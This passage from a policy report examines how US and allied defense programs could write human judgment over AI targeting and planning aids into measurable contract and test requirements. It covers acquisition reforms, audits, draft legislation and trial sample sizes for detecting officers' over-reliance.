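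The ministry's AI policy of 2022, as quoted by Boardman and McNeish, describes the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes as "essential". It also calls for a clear and consistent account of how people exercise control and of the "nature and limitations of that control". This is easier to check than the American call for appropriate levels of judgment, because an inspector could ask for the launcher aid's account and compare it with practice. The account would be false if it stated that officers review earlier images before approving a target, but the logs showed that they opened those images for one detection in ten.

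But the policy does not set a minimum, so an honest account might show that officers have one minute per entry and rarely check. The Dstl researchers' example requirements could supply a minimum once someone filled in the brackets, but Boardman and McNeish state that their paper should not be taken as the ministry's view or as present or future policy.

### The missing thresholds

Some of the strongest criticism comes from the researchers themselves. Van Diggelen and colleagues say it is still unclear how to turn meaningful human control into concrete, verifiable design requirements, and argue that the concept can serve its purpose only if it has specific, measurable criteria. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as an unambiguous statement that can be tested or measured. By that definition, "[sufficient time]" is only a template for a requirement, because it doesn't specify a measurable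 time.

They reply that no single approach to human involvement suits every application, because the purpose, threat, time pressure and risks differ. Each project must therefore do its own analysis and set its own criteria. HFM-330 also found no universal solution. This is a good reason not to impose one number on all systems.

NATO has less reason to leave the method of measurement open than to leave the pass mark open. Two programs could both measure "sufficient time" in seconds, but "sufficient freedom of choice" has no unit. One program might count the options on the screen while another asked officers how free they felt, and nobody could compare the results. NATO could standardise what testers measure and how, and let each country set the pass mark. For example, every program might report the share of planted errors that its officers accepted at the expected pace of work. One ally might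 allow 5 per cent and another 15, but each would know the other's limit before their officers worked from a shared queue.

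## How requirements reach contracts and tests, and where they are lost

A country that sets a pass mark for human performance still has to get it into a contract and then into a test. Suppose the US Army decides that trained officers who review thirty of the launcher aid's detections an hour may approve no more than 10 per cent of the false ones. That limit has to be kept through the capability document, solicitation, choice of supplier, development, operational test, fielding and every later software update. Different people control each step, and most of them can drop the limit without breaking a rule.

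*User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026) examines how human factors work fares in defense software. Ratanaphruks, a human factors researcher who now consults on strategy for defense contractors, suggests three likely reasons why HSI policy doesn't become practice: contracts leave out human factors work, reviews come too rarely to influence the software, and human factors specialists have little power inside the companies.

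### From the capability document to the contract

An office of the military service that will use the aid writes the capability document, which describes what users need. It often does this before anyone has a prototype, so the writers may not know whether a figure such as 10 per cent is achievable. They can avoid committing to a figure by using a phrase such as "supports rapid and accurate decisions", which keeps the subject in the document but gives testers nothing to measure.

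The department designates its most critical requirements as key performance parameters and the next most important as key system attributes. When money or time runs short, a program manager can more easily trade away a requirement that has neither label. Ratanaphruks, drawing on earlier work, reports that programs often don't have to give HSI either label, which in effect makes it optional.

The capability document guides the program office but does not bind the supplier, so the program manager and the contracting officer have to restate the limit in the solicitation, which invites companies to bid. They have a legitimate reason to leave it out, since officers' decisions depend partly on training, staffing and fatigue, which the supplier does not control. They may instead require something the supplier does control, such as 90 per cent detection accuracy. A supplier could meet that requirement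 even if officers using its screen approved every false detection.

Source selection can remove whatever human factors work is left. Suppose two companies offer equally accurate software, one for $20 million and the other for $21.5 million because its bid includes four rounds of trials with officers. If the solicitation's only criteria are accuracy and price, the company that planned the trials loses, and it will probably leave them out of its next bid. Ratanaphruks describes this pattern in purchases where companies compete on price, particularly when they start from a prototype or a commercial product.

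### From development to the next update

During development, the program manager can spend the money for trials on something else or schedule them too late to change the design. Under the older acquisition process, programs often considered human factors only at infrequent milestone reviews, while agile developers changed their software every few weeks. By the time reviewers learned that officers never opened the earlier images, the supplier might have built the rest of the product around that screen.

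The supplier's human factors engineers may be unable to force a design change. Ratanaphruks notes that the large traditional contractors usually place them in systems or safety organisations, where they check compliance and have limited influence on design. In commercial software companies, designers work alongside developers throughout. If the contract set no limit on how many false detections officers could approve, a compliance engineer who saw them approve a quarter could do little more than record it.

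The operational test gives people outside the program more control. Federal law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The service's test agency can still drop the limit for practical reasons. To check whether the aid meets it, the agency needs images with known answers, many false detections and enough officers. If a commander lends six officers for one day, the agency may learn only that they found the aid easy to operate.

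A bad test result doesn't necessarily stop fielding. The official who decides can accept the shortfall as a risk, especially during a war, when the alternative is to leave units with nothing. A commander can also invalidate a good result by changing how people use the system. If the agency tested officers at thirty entries an hour and a headquarters then gives one officer sixty, the software is the same, but the test no longer reflects the officer's workload.

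The requirement is easiest to lose during software updates, because it can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. The supplier retrains the detection model, runs its automated tests and releases the new version. Trials with officers are too slow to repeat for every update, so their results may come from a version that is no longer in use.

### Ten programs scored from public sources

Ratanaphruks tested whether the way the military buys software is associated with better human factors work. The sample contained ten programs, seven of them from the Army: the TITAN intelligence ground station, a soldier-worn headset (SBMC/IVAS), the HADES surveillance aircraft, the AFATDS artillery system, the CPCE and JBC-P command systems, and the DCGS-A intelligence system. The others were the Air Force's KRADOS and ABMS and the Navy's Forge. The Army's large share was unintentional and reflects how much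 the Army publishes about its software.

Ratanaphruks added together each program's scores on five equally weighted dimensions. Four covered how the military bought the software and how the contractor developed it, including the acquisition pathway, the type of contractor and signs of regular contact with users. The fifth covered the product, judged from evidence such as test reports, assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and press accounts of adoption and user satisfaction. All the evidence came from public sources.

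TITAN, SBMC/IVAS and KRADOS scored highest. They used rapid-prototyping or software pathways and flexible agreements, and worked with either newer defense technology companies or traditional contractors that had adopted some of those companies' methods. DCGS-A and JBC-P scored among the lowest. Programs that began before the 2020s generally scored lower, and programs that scored higher on buying and development also tended to score higher on the product.

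AFATDS was an exception to the pattern because it used more traditional contractors but scored well for both development practice and the product. The Army had brought in human factors specialists and made soldiers' feedback part of each development cycle, an approach called Soldier-Centered Agile. Without such work, DCGS-A had usability problems that frustrated analysts so much that many preferred commercial alternatives. Matters improved substantially after the Army changed the vendor and development methods.

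Part of the main result follows from the scoring method, because the total includes points for using a modern acquisition pathway. Programs on these pathways will tend to score higher even if the pathway does nothing for users. Comparing the first four scores with the product score avoids this problem, but ten programs are too few to separate the effects of pathway, contractor and age. Testers and journalists have also had more time to document the failures of older programs. Ratanaphruks acknowledges the age bias and the gaps in public information, and presents the results as associations rather than causes.

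The headset is a good reason for caution, because early contact with users was not enough to make it usable. Microsoft developed it under a flexible agreement with repeated soldier trials, but it took a realistic operational test in 2022 to show how serious the problem was. Most soldiers in that test reported symptoms such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) cites the headset as an example of costly weapon programs that wasted billions while often failing to deliver a usable capability. Ratanaphruks notes that the headset's product score would probably have been lower before the company Anduril took over the work.

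The product score also measures usability, which is different from reliance. Ratanaphruks counts willing adoption and lower cognitive burden as signs of success, and officers who approved every detection would show both. TITAN, whose AI helps find targets, is the program most like the launcher aid. Its high score suggests soldiers can use it comfortably, but not that they catch its mistakes.

### What GAO found in the department's AI programs

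GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports a survey of ten AI projects, one from each of ten parts of the department, including the military services. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025, so the answers came before the January 2026 AI strategy and its instruction to programs to move faster.

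Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Without monitoring, the launcher aid's team would have no routine way to notice that a new model had begun to mistake cranes for launchers. To find out whether officers were approving the mistakes, the team would have to record the officers' decisions as well as monitor the outputs.

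Nine of the ten had established or begun to establish oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the audit, adds two practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that tools for applying the department's responsible-AI guidance were unavailable on classified networks, where an aid like the one in the example would probably run. The Air Force reported that too little information was available about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. Without that information, an HSI team has to measure a model's failures itself before it can tell officers where the model is likely to fail.

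The department's Chief Digital and AI Office is supposed to help programs with such problems but has had few people to do so. By February 2026 it had filled three of ten authorised responsible-AI positions, and it did not expect to fill the rest while it was restructuring. The council through which the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and act on staffing. The department agreed, but NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October.

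Staffing alone may not direct attention to over-reliance. GAO describes a department plan to use responsible AI to build trust and accuracy, and so overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. That goal suits an aid that officers wrongly ignore, but not one whose false detections they already accept too readily. An office that measured its success by adoption would have little reason to check whether officers were ignoring an aid or relying on it too much.

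The ten cases are a small sample, and they show only whether offices had considered risks and monitoring, not how well officers performed with the systems.

One program's findings about its users may not reach the next program. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Defense Department and three civilian agencies require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and all four agreed. Without such a rule, an Army team could discover that officers ignore the confidence score on a display, and a Navy team could buy the same display a year later without knowing this.

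### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

Four changes have altered the route from requirement to contract since early 2025.

The first concerned the choice of pathway. *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo* (Albon, 2025) reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed the department to use its Software Acquisition Pathway. Programs on this pathway deliver software in small, frequent releases and work from a short statement of needs that they can revise. The department created the pathway in 2020 and had already exempted these programs from much of the joint requirements process.

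In August 2025 the department ordered an end to that process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, and left the services to approve most of their own requirements. A service can now set a limit on accepted errors without persuading a joint board, but it can also leave the limit out without a joint board noticing. Losing joint review may matter less than it seems, because Ratanaphruks says the old process often treated human factors as paperwork for a review or as an afterthought.

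The acquisition reform of November 2025 then replaced program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who oversee groups of related programs and are accountable for delivering them quickly. One executive might be responsible for the launcher aid, the planning tool and the map that displays both. That person would be well placed to order a test of the three together, which would show whether one false detection could appear to confirm itself, but could also cut the test to meet a delivery date.

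The most detailed new rules are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It covers all software, whether or not an acquisition program buys it, except research and prototypes paid for with early development funds. The exception ends when a prototype moves into acquisition or operational use, but by then the supplier may have already decided which images the officer sees first.

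It helps users by requiring the services and agencies to engage representative users regularly, through methods such as interviews and usability tests, and to carry out and measure human-centred design under DoDI 5000.95, the HSI instruction. Programs on the software pathway must have agreements that commit users to continuous, active involvement. The glossary defines human-centred design in terms of people's limitations and capabilities, which is broad enough to include a tendency to accept wrong advice.

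The instruction also requires measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability. Programs must verify before deployment that performance is satisfactory and monitor it in operation. The benchmark could be the share of false detections that officers approve or the detection model's accuracy on stored images. A hurried program team is likely to choose accuracy because they can measure it overnight without any officers.

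*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department treats AI-written code as unverified input and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. The instruction has no equivalent rule for AI recommendations about targets or plans. An officer cannot test a strike the way a developer can run code in a test environment, so the case for checking the recommendation is stronger. The code rule also has a weakness, since a developer can approve a change as carelessly as an officer can approve a detection.

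The default ways of seeking suppliers are now commercial solutions openings, which invite companies to propose solutions to a problem, and other transactions, which are agreements exempt from many standard procurement rules. Both make contracts more flexible, but neither automatically includes the human engineering standards. A program manager can negotiate a limit on how many of the AI's errors the officer accepts and pay the supplier to redesign the screen, but one who doesn't understand automation bias could leave the officer's performance out of the agreement.

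Officials also have to consider existing products before they commission new ones. If a headquarters subscribes to a commercial planning tool, the supplier may replace the tool's language model at any time. The instruction requires software teams to record the models and versions they use to "generate or test" software. On a narrow reading, this covers the model that wrote the planning tool's code, but not the one that summarises intelligence reports. A buyer should therefore negotiate separately for advance notice of model changes.

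### Earlier users or weaker reviews

Supporters of the reforms can argue that frequent releases involve users earlier. An officer who finds the earlier images too hard to open can report it in the first month, and the supplier can move the button in the second. Under the older process, the officer might have had to wait for a milestone review and then for the money to redesign a finished product. Ratanaphruks's results, though limited, offer some support for this argument, as does the experience of AFATDS.

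The opposing argument is that formal reviews gave human factors findings whatever force they had. A specialist at a review could object in writing, and a senior official had to answer the objection or accept the risk. In a two-week development cycle, the same finding joins a list of several hundred requested changes, and the program manager can rank it near the bottom every cycle without ever rejecting it.

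Both arguments describe real effects, but they apply to different problems. Users quickly notice and complain about a confusing menu or a slow map, so frequent contact with them should make software easier to use. But they rarely notice when they have accepted bad advice. In Buçinca's experiment, people preferred the designs that let them rely on the AI when it was wrong. A supplier that responded quickly to such preferences might remove the step that opens the earlier images, and users would report higher satisfaction in the next survey.

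The September instruction could strengthen this tendency, because it requires software teams to collect user satisfaction and usage data. It could also help counter it, because the same instruments could record whether officers open another source before they approve a detection, and contracts must give the government access to suppliers' performance data. Records that identify an officer fall under privacy rules, so a program would need to plan how to store and use them. Unlike a test with planted errors, these records also would not show which detections were false, because nobody knows that at the time.

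Frequent releases can replace the usability work of the old milestone reviews fairly well. A program also needs someone outside it with the authority those reviews had, who can hold back a release when officers accept too many errors. A service could give that power to its test agency without bringing back the rest of the milestone system.

### Rules for testing people with AI

In briefing slides, CSIAC (2025), a defense information centre, separates the department's test policies by how binding they are. Instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. Most of the detailed material on people and AI is in the guidebooks.

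The Department of Defense's general rule for testing is *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (November 2020). It covers operational tests with representative users, but it also calls for automated testing "to the maximum extent possible for user acceptance" and for evaluating mission effectiveness. Automated tests can confirm that a button works after an update, but they cannot show whether a tired officer will press it without looking at the image.

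The operational test office, whose director reports on whether systems work in realistic conditions, issued a manual for AI in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoDM 5000.101, sets procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its authority comes partly from Directive 3000.09, so the pending revision of that directive could require changes to the manual. The office issued the Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), or DoDM 5000.96, on the same day.

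The newest instruction, from September 2026, tells software teams to follow the software manual, but its references omit the AI manual. A team buying a launcher aid could therefore work through every test document the instruction lists without finding the one written for AI. The omission does not cancel the AI manual, and no replacement is known.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes HSI, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the subjects of developmental testing, which takes place while a product is still changing. The Chief Digital and AI Office has published a separate framework to help programs plan HSI tests of AI, with advice on topics such as usability, workload and trust. A tester can cite either document to argue for trials with officers, but a program manager can refuse without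 breaking any rule.

| Document | Date | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoDI 5000.89 | November 2020 | Testing in general | In force; the September 2026 instruction relies on it |
| DoDI 5000.98 | December 2024 | Operational testing in general | In force; the September 2026 instruction relies on it |
| DoDM 5000.96 | December 2024 | Operational testing of software | In force; the September 2026 instruction relies on it |
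| DoDM 5000.101 | December 2024 | Operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Probably in force; missing from the September 2026 references |
| AI test guidebook | February 2025 | Developmental testing of AI | Advice only |
| Chief Digital and AI Office framework | Before the 2025 restructuring | Planning HSI tests of AI | Advice only |

Under the September instruction, developmental tests must show that the supplier has met the contract's technical performance requirements. If the limit on accepted errors never reached the contract, developmental testers have no duty to measure those errors. Operational testers have more freedom because they evaluate whether the software is effective and suitable in a realistic mission. They must accept automated test results and operational data as evidence if these have "sufficient operational fidelity", but they could reasonably refuse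 to treat a run of stored images as evidence about officers' judgment, since no officer took part.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and cut its contractor support. In his memo, he described some of the office's work as redundant and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. The cuts left fewer people outside the services who can examine a test plan and ask why it includes only correct detections. They did not directly reduce the number of soldiers who try out new equipment, because the services run their own operational tests.

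That independence matters most for findings a service would prefer not to hear. A service that has promised to field an aid within months has little reason to search for errors its officers accept. The office's published reports are also among the few public records of how equipment performs with its users, and Ratanaphruks relied partly on them to judge products. If a smaller office publishes less, future programs may look better in such studies only because nobody has documented their faults.

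### Proposals for joint testing

Several researchers have proposed changes to what the department tests. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has concentrated on the technical product's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits together with its operators. They identify the integration of AI into human work as a research gap between testing systems and studying AI's effects on society. Most of what a commander needs to know about the launcher aid falls in this gap, such as how the night-shift officer uses the screen. The commander can't learn that from the detection model's accuracy, which its developers can provide, or from the consequences of a bad strike, which will eventually become public.

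CNAS (2025) recommends revising measures repeatedly as testing proceeds, because technical measures of a model or system may not match its performance in operations. For example, if a more accurate model led officers to check its output less, a program that tracked only accuracy would still report an improvement. Revising measures complicates contracts, because a supplier needs to know what it must achieve before it sets a price. A contract could fix the limit on accepted errors and let testers revise the images and conditions they use to measure those errors.

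*The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* suggests letting validated evidence from developmental tests count towards operational findings earlier in a system's life, to narrow the gap between fast fielding and slow testing. The September instruction takes a similar approach. This could save considerable time if officers took part in the developmental tests. If they did not, the operational evaluation would rely on evidence gathered without them, and reviewers would have less time to correct the problem.

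Current regulations and specifications also have no standard terms for testing AI, and some of the necessary terms do not exist, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine. The magazine points out that existing pilot ratings reflect the pilot's skill and alertness as well as the aircraft. Any limit on accepted errors has the same problem, because the result depends on both the user and the aid. If the officers in a test approve 15 per cent of the false detections and the contract allows 10, the supplier can blame their training and the Army can blame the screen. A comparison group working without the aid would help settle the dispute, but the contract has to provide for one before the test begins.

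## Writing human judgment as testable requirements

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives a buyer and a supplier no number to test against, such as whether officers may approve 10 or 15 per cent of false detections. A program can make part of the phrase testable by identifying what an officer needs to judge a recommendation and writing each need as a requirement with a threshold. Whether the officer judges well and who answers for the result are much harder to specify.

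### The drafts in Congress

Members of Congress tried to make the phrase more specific in June 2026. According to Liang, the Senate committee's defense bill would require supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the system, fail-safes for manual control, adequate monitoring data, records of how the system selected targets, and compliance with the law of armed conflict. An inspector can check for most of these features. But the officer who approved the strike on the crane could already see the queue, stop the process and reject the label.

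Some of the wording came from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Kelly. The bill also calls for regular tests of operators' skill at identifying targets by hand, and for published benchmarks of "human-machine team performance" within 18 months. Those benchmarks could supply the missing numbers, but they would apply to AI components in autonomous weapons, so software that only advises a person would not have to meet them. The bill's design requirements cover AI capabilities in general, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

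The committee based its text mainly on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to life, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The levels classify risk, and the bill does not specify what an officer must be able to do at Level 2 that is unnecessary at Level 1. An AI capability that is not a weapon is at Level 2 if it uses private data or if its failure would severely affect the mission. The definition does not mention civilian deaths. A separate exception for "systems that are not weapon systems" might exclude the planning tool, although other clauses cover AI capabilities in general.

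The House bill is clearer about decision aids. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a section that would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". The section would settle whether the human-judgment rule covers tools like Maven, but would leave open what the rule requires of them.

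Neither the House nor the Senate version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compare a bill that the full House had passed with one that had only passed a Senate committee. A July vote to move the Senate bill towards debate failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

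### Five conditions for judgment

Researchers have been attempting a similar translation for years. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) accepts that meaningful human control still offers too little explicit guidance for practical use. The paper starts from two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to human reasons and intentions. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person must be able to control the system and bear moral responsibility for what it does.

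Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) divides control over autonomous weapons into more practical parts, including awareness, control of the context, predictability and accountability. It treats automation bias as a failure of awareness. Calvert objects that Kwik's framework concentrates on the operator, when many other people influence the result.

Both frameworks were written with machines that act on their own in mind. A decision aid is simpler because a person always decides, so a program can begin with what that person needs. For the launcher aid, there are at least five conditions:

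- The officer has time to check a detection at the pace the headquarters expects.
- The officer can see the evidence for and against the label, including evidence the aid did not use.
- The officer knows where the aid tends to fail. Teams of people and AI are more likely to outperform either alone if they have trained on each other's strengths and weaknesses, according to research that *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews.
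- The officer can reject or postpone a recommendation without extra effort or delay.
- The officer leaves a record of what was on the screen and why he or she decided as they did.

The written record belongs on the list because without it, other people cannot tell whether the officer exercised any judgment, although an officer can judge well without writing anything down.

The list is still too vague for a contract. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues say that turning values and laws into concrete requirements is one of the two main challenges in designing such systems. In their example, somebody has to specify what safety involves and how software can assess it before the software can warn an operator about a dangerous situation.

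### Six illustrative requirements

The requirements below are illustrations for the launcher aid. They do not come from any contract or standard, and the thresholds are invented. "Trained officers" means officers who have completed the unit's normal course on the aid. A "standard shift" is a simulated night shift with radio traffic, images from towns and open country, and 30 detections an hour for each officer.

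| Condition | Illustrative requirement | Users and conditions | Measure and threshold | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time | The system shall let officers complete a full check at the required pace | Trained officers on a standard shift | Average time to examine an earlier image and one other source: 90 seconds or less | Timed trial in a simulator |
| 2. Evidence | The software shall show the latest earlier image beside each detection, with both dates, or state that none exists | Any user; stored detections from every region in the contract | Correct display for more than 99 per cent of detections, with 95 per cent confidence | Automated test |
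| 3. Limits | The display and training shall enable officers to estimate the aid's accuracy | Trained officers, one month after the course; towns and open country, by day and at night | At least 90 per cent of officers within ten percentage points in all four settings | Written test, compared with measured accuracy |
| 4. Rejection | The software shall make rejecting or postponing a detection as easy as approving it | Trained officers, with short and long queues | No more clicks or enforced delay than for approval, and no approval by lapse of time | Inspection and demonstration |
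| 5. Reliance | Officers using the aid shall reject false detections without discarding true ones | Trained officers on a standard shift, with results for towns at night reported separately | Fewer than 5 per cent of false detections approved and fewer than 15 per cent of true ones rejected, each with 95 per cent confidence | Simulator trial with planted errors |
| 6. Record | The software shall record what the officer saw and did, and the reason the officer gave | Trained officers on a standard shift | A reviewer can reconstruct the evidence and the reason for at least 95 per cent of sampled decisions | Inspection of the trial's logs |

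Checking 30 detections at 90 seconds each takes 45 minutes, which fits within the 48 minutes the officer has for this each hour. The first requirement therefore depends on both the software and the pace of work.

The fifth requirement turns the two rates in the reliance table into limits, because an officer can work under all the conditions the other requirements set and still approve everything. Testers should count a detection still postponed at the end of the shift as rejected, since officers could otherwise pass by postponing every difficult case. The six requirements do not cover real launchers that the aid leaves unmarked, so a program would also need a limit on omission errors.

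A contract can hold the supplier to the second, fourth and sixth requirements, which concern only the software. The other three also depend on training, staffing or the officers themselves, so the Army would have to accept some of the responsibility in writing. It could guarantee a certain amount of training and a maximum pace, and the supplier's obligation would apply only when those conditions were met.

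The same approach works for the planning tool. Its reliance requirement could limit the share of officers whose plans depend on the bridge even though an unused report described it as down.

A limit of 5 per cent may turn out to be too strict. Kahn and colleagues' adjusted estimate for West Point cadets was 8.3 per cent when the AI was wrong, even though those cadets had given their own answers first. If officers fail the trial, the program can redesign the display, slow the queue or restrict the aid to open country. It can also raise the limit if somebody approves the higher figure.

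The result also depends on how testers choose the cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with an AI's help were misled 1.7 per cent of the time, counting only cases where the team's first answer was right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 harder questions on which confidence was low. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. A supplier who chose the test images could therefore make a limit of 5 per cent easy to meet. The contract should fix the mix of easy and difficult errors, and preferably have independent analysts rate the difficulty before any officer sees the images.

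### How many trials a claim needs

Officers who reject every false detection in a test may have been lucky. If their true rate of approving false detections is *p*, the chance of seeing no approvals in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the test needs enough trials to make that chance 5 per cent or less when *p* equals the highest rate the requirement allows.

For a limit of 5 per cent, testers need 59 trials without a mistake, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Officers whose true error rate was 5 per cent would get through 59 trials without a mistake slightly less than one time in 20. For a limit of 1 per cent, the automated test of the second requirement would need 299 stored detections, if all of them displayed correctly.

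These are the smallest possible tests, and even good teams can easily fail them. Officers who approve only 2 per cent of false detections are well inside the 5 per cent limit, but they would fail the 59-trial test about 70 per cent of the time because it allows no mistakes. A larger test can allow a few mistakes and still support the same claim.

| False detections officers may approve | Independent trials needed for the 5 per cent limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2 per cent |
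|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

Testers have to choose the row before the test starts. If they start with 59 trials, see one mistake and then extend the test to 93, the officers have had two chances to pass and the confidence is below 95 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent, and decisions by the same officer usually are not. An officer who trusts the aid too much will approve several false detections, while a sceptical colleague approves none, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than one decision by each of ten people. Statisticians often adjust for this by multiplying the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. With ten trials per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The 59 trials then become about 112,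 which requires 12 officers, and the 299 trials for the 1 per cent limit become about 568, which requires 57.

This formula is approximate and tends to be conservative when the test allows no mistakes. Not knowing the correlation beforehand is a bigger problem. A program could estimate it from a pilot trial or reduce its effect by giving more officers fewer trials each. With five false detections per officer, the multiplier falls to 1.4, and 17 officers would be enough.

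The images need to vary too. If all 12 officers see the same ten false detections, the trial covers only ten of the aid's mistakes, and all ten might be easy to spot. Giving each officer a different set would be better, but it requires 120 false detections whose true identity the testers know.

The trial would be affordable. If one detection in five is false, each officer has to review 50 detections to meet ten false ones, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at the standard pace, or 20 hours for all 12 officers. If testers planted errors at a more realistic rate of one in 50, each officer would review 500 detections over nearly 17 hours, and the trial would take 200 officer-hours. That would still cost little compared with most weapon programs, but it is too much to repeat every month. Testing a separate claim for each of four settings would take roughly four times as many trials.

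Passing would support a claim about officers' average performance as a group, but it would not certify any individual officer. Each officer gets ten trials, and one who approves a fifth of false detections still has about an 11 per cent chance of making no mistakes. To certify individuals to the 5 per cent limit, a headquarters would need at least 59 trials from each person.

### After a model update

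The trial's result applies only to the version of the aid that the officers used. Suppose the supplier replaces the detection model, and the new one no longer mistakes cranes for launchers but sometimes mistakes buses for them. The officers have learned to be suspicious of cranes. If they approve 4 per cent of familiar errors but half of the new ones, and the new kind makes up a fifth of all errors, they will approve about 13 per cent of all errors. The old trial could not have shown this because it contained no buses.

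After a model update, the supplier can rerun the display test overnight and confirm just as quickly that the software still records decisions and makes rejecting a recommendation as easy as accepting it. However, officers may no longer meet the requirement to know the aid's limits, even if the update improves the aid. If an officer has correctly learned that the aid is right 60 per cent of the time among buildings at night, and the new model is right 80 per cent of the time, the officer's estimate is now 20 percentage points too low.

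Testing the reliance requirement requires human participants. A trial limited to the new kinds of error would take 12 officers less than two hours each if one detection in five were false. The headquarters could keep using the tested version until the trial was over. This works only if the supplier can identify what has changed and the contract lets the buyer postpone an update.

The two Senate bills treat updates differently. Under the Coons-Reed bill, a verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant", so a headquarters that received a new model every month could go through 36 models under one verification. The bill would require further testing after changes to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded, but it is unclear whether officers' ability to notice a false label would count as such a feature. Kelly's bill would require retesting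 after any significant software update or change in the operating environment. Judging by the arithmetic, that is closer to what is needed, but "significant" needs a definition, and the certification covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision.

### Decisions without a right answer

Testers can count how often someone correctly judges whether a truck is a rocket launcher, but they have no known right answer to score against when a commander has to choose between three river crossings. The enemy reacts to the crossing chosen, so the commander may never learn which was best. Many of the most important command decisions are like this.

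Testers can still check whether the commander's choice responds to the evidence. Suppose a language model recommends to two groups of planning officers that they cross at the northern bridge. One group's source reports show that the bridge can carry tanks, and the other group's show that it cannot. If both groups choose the northern bridge equally often, the officers are following the recommendation regardless of the evidence. The testers can conclude this without deciding which crossing was best. But the method works only for facts that plainly ought to matter, and officers could pass the test while choosing badly for other reasons.

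Lawyers also object that lawful judgment requires more than correct identification. Even if the truck is a launcher, the strike may be unlawful because the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer could score perfectly on the fifth requirement without making that comparison.

Calvert describes work by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini that gives a person three roles in controlling autonomous weapons: a fail-safe, someone who can be held accountable, and a moral agent. A trial with planted errors mainly tests the fail-safe role. Testers could extend the trial slightly by placing a hospital beside some of the real launchers and recording whether officers notice it and refer the case to a lawyer. They would then know whether the legal question reached somebody qualified to answer it. They should not score the answer itself, because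 experienced lawyers can disagree about what harm is excessive.

### Fixed numbers and changing circumstances

Any threshold gives a supplier an incentive to design for the test. A supplier who knows that the trial will include cranes can add a warning about cranes but not about buses. The supplier could also make the aid withhold doubtful detections, so that it reports fewer false detections but misses more launchers. Programs can reduce both problems by drawing new cases after the supplier has delivered the software and by also limiting how many launchers the aid may miss.

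Officers may also behave differently when they know somebody is watching. The headquarters can use the same record to check for this. If officers opened another source for 90 per cent of detections during the trial but only 10 per cent in service, the headquarters should no longer rely on the trial's result.

NATO's HFM-330 group had already concluded that no single solution fits every system. Heijnen and colleagues add that values change over time, and they favour repeated feedback between the people who govern, design, develop and operate a system. Such feedback is better than relying on a figure written into a contract five years before a war.

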